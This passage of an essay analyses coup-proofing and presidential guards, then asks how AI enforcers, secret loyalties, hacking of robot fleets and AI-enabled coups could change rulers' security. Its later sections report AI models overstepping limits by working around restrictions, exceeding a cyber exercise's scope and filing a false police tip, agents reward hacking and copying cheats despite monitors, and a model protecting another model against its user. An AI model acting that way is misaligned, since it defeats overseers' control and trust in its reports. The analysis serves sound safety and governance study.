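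Many of the mutineers had been fighting in the regions with the heaviest losses. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou argues in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) that juntas concentrate power in a few senior officers while junior ones suffer the consequences of a failing war. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit had already mutinied over shortages and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* had predicted instability in Niger and Guinea, because one section of the armed forces had taken power there without serving the interests of the rest.

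### How often do guards turn on rulers?

No one seems to have published a reliable count of how often guards lead coups compared with regular units. Albrecht and colleagues attribute 191 of their 477 coups to members of the political elite and the other 286 to officers outside it. They count heads of republican guards as part of the elite, along with defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of juntas, but a junior guard officer like Ondo Obiang would normally count as an outsider.

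Shorter lists are also unreliable. One by ISS wrongly attributes two coups to presidential guards. Mali's guard tried to reverse the coup of 2012, and Guinea's guard fought the special forces who carried out the coup of 2021.

Matthews's estimates suggest how common betrayal by guards would have to be to outweigh the protection they give. Plotters captured the ruler in about 56 per cent of attempts when there was no separate presidential guard and 28 per cent when there was one. Combined with the success rates above, these figures imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts would succeed without a guard and 42 with one. But Matthews left out attempts that the guards had helped to plan, so the estimates apply only to guards that were not part of the plot.

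If coups by guards came on top of those 100 attempts and succeeded 84 per cent of the time, about 19 of them would cancel the benefit. Guards would then be responsible for 16 of 58 successful coups, or 28 per cent. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven successful coups in Africa from 2020 to 2025. Presidential guards led two of them, in Niger and Gabon, or 18 per cent. Including Guinea's special forces and the officers in Guinea-Bissau raises the share to 36 per cent. Whether the share exceeds 28 per cent therefore depends on how one classifies those two cases. The sample is also too small to show whether coups by guards cancel the benefit, and it includes countries that may have had no separate guard.

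Even a complete list of coups would overstate the danger that guards pose to rulers, because it would leave out the coups that guards deterred. Suppose fifty presidents have guards, and the guards deter plots that would have overthrown ten of the presidents but overthrow five others themselves. The guards would have saved twice as many presidents as they overthrew, but historians would know only about the five. A fair estimate would have to follow every guard through every year, including the years when nothing happened. De Bruin's data come closest to this, and in them new presidential guards had no clear association with coup attempts in the following year.

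Periods of calm are also hard to interpret. Gabon's guard served for almost sixty years before its commander removed a president, but the French garrison and oil money probably partly explain the calm.

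## AI systems as loyal enforcers

Guards overthrow rulers to protect their own positions or pursue their own ambitions. An AI system that does the coercive work of soldiers, police or informers might have neither motive. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such systems could let a leader do without other people's cooperation. They worry mainly about people using AI to seize power, but the same systems could also protect a ruler already in power.

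### Why loyal AI systems would change a ruler's position

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, resign, strike or warn others, so the ruler has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI systems could do all this work, a ruler could replace these people with systems that have singular loyalty, meaning they obey one person or small group above laws and institutions. The ruler could later replace even the supporters who helped him do this.

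A ruler could acquire loyal robot soldiers without announcing that plan. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a country in a dangerous rivalry hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president. Human soldiers in America are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes it very hard for a president to get their help in an illegal seizure of power.

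A leader might need to replace only part of the armed forces with AI systems. Davidson suggests that a loyal tenth could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing during the crisis. This fits Singh's account of coups and Quinlivan's point that a parallel military doesn't have to be able to beat the whole army.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, seeming to serve the ruler or institution using it while working for someone else, such as the ruler's rival. Davidson and his co-authors think that executives of AI companies would be best placed to arrange this, because one generation of AI systems may help to build the next, including military ones. Researchers have already trained models that hide their real aim until they can act on it. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and few people could have put it into a widely used system without anyone noticing.

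Davidson and his co-authors use the word "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do. Their definition includes executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on his own power, as in Venezuela. A ruler who replaces his guards with robots to prevent his own overthrow is coup-proofing, but in a democracy he might also be carrying out an executive coup.

These arguments are forecasts about systems far more capable than those of 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over thirty years. No such coup has happened, so the figure can only be a judgement, and it gives little indication of how soon any particular ruler could rely on such systems.

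### Which costs come from human traits

The known costs of coup-proofing have different causes, and an AI enforcer would share few of them:

| Cost | Human trait behind it | Would an AI enforcer share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced officers resent a rival force | Attachment to pay, rank and prestige | No, but the people it displaced would |
| Loyal appointees are less able | Able people have prospects under other rulers | No, because it has no career |
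| Divided forces coordinate badly | Officers who can coordinate can also plot | No, if the ruler trusted it enough not to divide it |
| Guard commanders seize power | Ambition and fear of dismissal | Not by design, but training can have unintended results |
| Trusted people are scarce | Trust depends on kinship and long acquaintance | No, because developers can copy it |
| Soldiers desert or refuse to fire | Conscience, fear and ties to the crowd | Only if developers trained it to refuse |

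The trade-off between loyalty and competence would probably weaken most. In the formal models, able subordinates are less loyal because the next ruler would also employ them or because they are better at judging when betrayal would benefit them. Neither reason applies to an AI system that gains nothing from a change of ruler, so a ruler could use the most capable system available.

AI enforcers might share another fault of loyal subordinates, telling a ruler what he wants to hear, but for a different reason. Saddam Hussein's officers sent him false reports because they were afraid of him. An AI system would have no such fear, but developers train language models to give answers that people prefer. This makes the models tend to agree with their users, according to research cited in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). A ruler could ask the system to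 be blunt, which would probably work better than it did when Saddam asked his ministers.

The improvement in coordination depends on how much the ruler trusts his AI systems. A ruler who fully trusted them could let them all work together. If he suspected the company that made them, he might buy from rival companies and restrict communication between the systems, and his forces could then fail much as Ngo Dinh Diem's divided army did at Ap Bac.

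A small ruling group such as Saddam's tribe would no longer have to supply the guards itself, and the size of the force would be limited by money and factories instead. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. Running 10,000 robots around the clock would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the first rate and less than $90 million at the second. But the lower rate is speculative, and humanoid robots would need to improve a lot before they could replace soldiers.

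Citizens would notice the difference between AI enforcers and human soldiers most in a mass revolt. Syria's soldiers went home in December 2024 once they expected the regime to fall. An AI enforcer that did not consider whether the regime would survive would keep firing after its defeat was obvious, and protesters could not win it over by promising to spare it. Tunisia's and Egypt's armies would not save their presidents in 2011, but a president with enough robot enforcers might not have needed the army's help.

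### The people behind the machines

Someone would still have to build, update, repair and direct the AI enforcers. The ruler would therefore still face the guardianship dilemma, but with engineers and suppliers instead of officers.

McMahon and Slantchev derive a condition under which a general gains from a coup: *Q*(*Pv* − *b*) > *c*, where *v* is what ruling would be worth to the person attempting it and *b* is what their present position is worth. For an AI system with no wish to rule, *v* is 0, so the left side is negative and the condition is never met. But the condition also applies to anyone who can give the system orders. Suppose an engineer with the access keys has a *P* of 0.95 and would value power as much as the ruler does, so that *v* is 1. If *Q* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.30, as in the earlier examples, the ruler has to make the engineer's present position worth about 0.58, on a scale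 where ruling is worth 1, to prevent a coup. If the engineer needs few accomplices, *c* might be only 0.10, and the position would have to be worth about 0.83.

A smaller plot is also easier to hide. If each person has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting the plot, as in the earlier example, a plot that needs two engineers has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 36 per cent for one that needs twenty officers. Informers in every barracks would be little use against the engineers' plot.

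Unlike most generals, engineers may find that nobody accepts them as rulers. With a *v* of 0.3, even the cheap coup is no longer worthwhile once the engineer's position is worth about 0.16. But an unpopular engineer, like a foreign guard commander, could still sell control of the palace to a local politician.

Companies that supply AI systems resemble foreign patrons, whose wishes often decided whether a ruler survived. A company might only have to withhold a software update or a spare part to bring a ruler down. A ruler could avoid this dependence by building his own systems, but few countries could do so, and he would then depend on his engineers.

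Outsiders might also hack the systems and take control of them. To turn a human guard, an enemy has to win over its members or commander, any of whom may report the approach. Machines that run the same software may all have the same flaw, which an attacker could use to take over many of them at once. Forethought warns that one company's AI could end up designing most of a country's military systems, so that a few flaws would leave most of them open to attack. It adds that today's systems are not autonomous enough or common enough for hacking to produce a coup.

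#### Soldiers who expect to lose their jobs

Officers may object to automation even more than to the new forces that De Bruin links to coup attempts, because automation threatens to eliminate their profession, not just to take some of their money and prestige.

Sudduth's model of purges suggests that plans to automate an army could provoke a coup. In the earlier example, officers tolerated a purge that cut their later chance of a successful coup to 20 per cent, because their chance that year was no better. An automated army might cut that later chance to 2 per cent, so they would do better to attempt a coup before the automated forces were in place.

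The ruler could promise generous pensions to the soldiers whom machines would replace, but this promise would be even harder to believe than the ones in the formal models. Once replaced, the soldiers would have nothing left to bargain with, because they couldn't hope, as soldiers dismissed after a war can, that the government will need them again.

Automation may still proceed without a coup if officers do not expect it to replace them. Armies buy drones to fight foreign enemies, and the soldiers who use them have reason to welcome them. By the time the drones could operate without soldiers, the officers might be too weak to object. By contrast, Alpha Condé's new battalion in Guinea was an obvious threat to the special forces from the day he announced it.

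#### When the ruler is ill or dead

Hafez al-Asad survived his brother's challenge in 1984 partly because he recovered in time to give orders. If an AI system obeyed only the ruler, no one could command it while he was in a coma. He could name an heir in advance, but that person would then gain control of the whole force when the ruler died or became incapable. An impatient heir might try to seize power sooner, and machines that accepted his credentials would presumably obey him, as the Omani sultan's foreign soldiers obeyed his son Qaboos.

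### How reliably present systems obey

A perfectly loyal enforcer would have to do what the ruler meant and stop where he wanted. Current AI systems often do this, but there are well-documented exceptions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes misbehaviour by the company's Claude models, which exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their tools. Some cases involved American government websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one model told a Philadelphia police website in July that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this from Anthropic in October and found that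 the site had marked the tip as spam.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", because when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considers the real-world effects minimal. More serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute had a model called Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

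In an assessment of other hacking incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had not turned from the exercise to another goal, coordinated with other agents or hidden evidence. In some cases it had tried to stop. This behaviour is very different from that of a guard commander planning to take power. It is closer to the excessive zeal that Greitens expects from agents competing for a ruler's favour, which can also harm the ruler. An enforcer that works around an obstacle might arrest a general whom the ruler was trying to reassure, or fire on a crowd that he meant only to contain.

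#### Using AI systems to watch each other

Rulers have long set security services to watch one another, and they might do the same with AI systems. Vaid's experiments on reward hacking bear on how well this would work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Some agents worked alone, while others could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

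In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Catching the cheats helped, but many agents still cheated. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated.

A monitor can detect a violation and still fail to stop others from copying it, which is a worrying result for a ruler. If one AI enforcer disobeyed an order and the others could read a record of it, punishing the first might not deter the rest, because they would also learn from the record how to disobey.

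Some of Vaid's results are more encouraging for anyone who wants to control such systems:

- Warnings from honest agents helped. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.
- Cheating mostly did not outlast the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat, 39 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents without that history.
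- Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

A ruler could therefore keep the systems from reading each other's records, or restart them often to clear their memories. Saddam kept his officers apart for similar reasons, and their coordination suffered. Restarting has no human equivalent, and it would be much easier than rotating generals. But each restart would also erase what the systems had learned about the enemy.

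Choosing a model that had behaved well in tests would also help, within limits. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a rival company's model did, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. The experiments also covered only programming problems, and giving a false answer to a faulty test is very different from mutiny. Anthropic describes misbehaviour closer to what a ruler would fear, in which a model acts against its user's instructions to protect another model. A watcher that did this could cover for the models it was meant to monitor.

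### How much coercion is automated now

No government is known to rely on AI systems as its main protection against a coup. Governments have automated parts of surveillance and warfare, but people still make most decisions to arrest or kill.

Rulers have probably automated surveillance more than any other part of enforcement. In China's Xinjiang region, the police have used software that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and picks out people for officers to investigate. Iran's police announced in 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. Such systems reduce the number of informers a regime needs, but it still needs people to make arrests and use force, as when Iranian police, Revolutionary Guard members and militiamen fired on crowds in January 2026.

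Some weapons can already select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Patriot air-defence batteries, for example, have had an automatic mode for decades, because an incoming missile leaves operators little time to decide. Guarding a palace is harder, since a machine would have to tell mutineers from loyal soldiers in the same uniform. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 all military AI systems followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for using them lawfully.

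The United States is now reorganising its forces around uncrewed weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

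This is a plan to build and use large numbers of cheap drones against foreign enemies. The plan describes less independence than the name suggests, because an uncrewed weapon may still have a remote human pilot. Under the memo, the services must also set up career paths in robotics, which they would hardly need if they expected to do without people soon.

The plan would concentrate control of such weapons in a single headquarters, which is the opposite of counterbalancing. Two features work against that concentration. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component command. A new combatant command also needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

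### Proposed safeguards and their weak points

Forethought recommends many precautions, mainly for democracies. It also raises most of the objections to these precautions, and the history of coup-proofing suggests a few more.

#### Systems that obey the law

Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the head of state. A president could then use robot soldiers against an invader but not against the legislature.

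Crises often involve disputes over what the law is. When a president and a court both claim to be acting legally, an AI system has to decide which to believe. Developers could train it to follow what the people who wrote its rules intended, but that would give those people enormous power. They could have it defer to a committee or a supreme court, but that body could use the systems to take over. Human soldiers would probably not follow judges who suddenly claimed to govern the country, but a system trained to defer to them might. Developers could also let the system interpret the law itself, but it might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would. Davidson and his co-authors do not choose among these options. They recommend testing systems on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before deploying them.

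A legal rule would also be only as reliable as the training that makes AI systems follow it. Claude persisted largely by getting around restrictions, and the agents in Vaid's experiments had explicit instructions not to cheat. In a dictatorship the rule would offer even less protection, because the ruler can change the law.

#### Several independent suppliers

Buying military AI from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to betray the government. The AI systems could also monitor each other. Vaid found that models differ greatly, which is a reason to monitor each system with one from a different company.

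This is counterbalancing with companies in place of armies, and it has similar limits. The suppliers have to be separate. If two contractors use the same company's AI to design their robots, that company could subvert both. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised is 0.25 per cent if they are independent, but it could be as high as 5 per cent if they rely on the same underlying system. Rival forces can also fight each other, as Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces have done since 2023. The people who command robot forces might start such a war out of resentment, though the robots themselves would not.

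#### People who can refuse

The third proposal keeps humans in the chain of command. Junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still have to give orders through them. Alternatively, any large operation could require the approval of several senior people, and a court could veto it. Davidson and his co-authors also suggest a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI system's judgement.

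Requiring several officials to approve an order helps a good deal if they decide independently. If each official has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an illegal order, requiring approval from three out of five cuts the chance that it goes ahead to less than 1 per cent. But officials who all expect the president to win may all agree, as officers do in a successful coup. The rule can also delay or block a legitimate defence. If a surprise attack leaves each official with a 20 per cent chance of being out of reach, there is about a 6 per cent chance that too few remain to approve a response. Armies that fear losing a fast-moving war will press to remove such delays.

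This safeguard's value depends on whether people would refuse. Parsons (2025) argues in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* that a soldier's duty to obey civilian leaders is not absolute, and that political neutrality requires disobedience in some extraordinary circumstances. The record is mixed, as the Egyptian army's conduct in 2011 and 2013 shows. Human refusal is unreliable, but it has sometimes been the only remaining check.

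Davidson and his co-authors tentatively suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down a rebellion at home, so a ruler would still have to persuade them to do it. The ban would also prevent an elected president from using these weapons against mutinous soldiers, which might be a problem for a president without the kind of foreign help that Benin's president received in 2025.

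Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but they expect that some would be hard for one person to undo, particularly terms in contracts with suppliers. An autocrat who wants AI enforcers to stay in power has no reason to accept a judge's veto, so a supplier's terms may be the only limit on him. But a company able to enforce those terms by switching off a dictator's robots could also switch off an elected government's robots during a coup.
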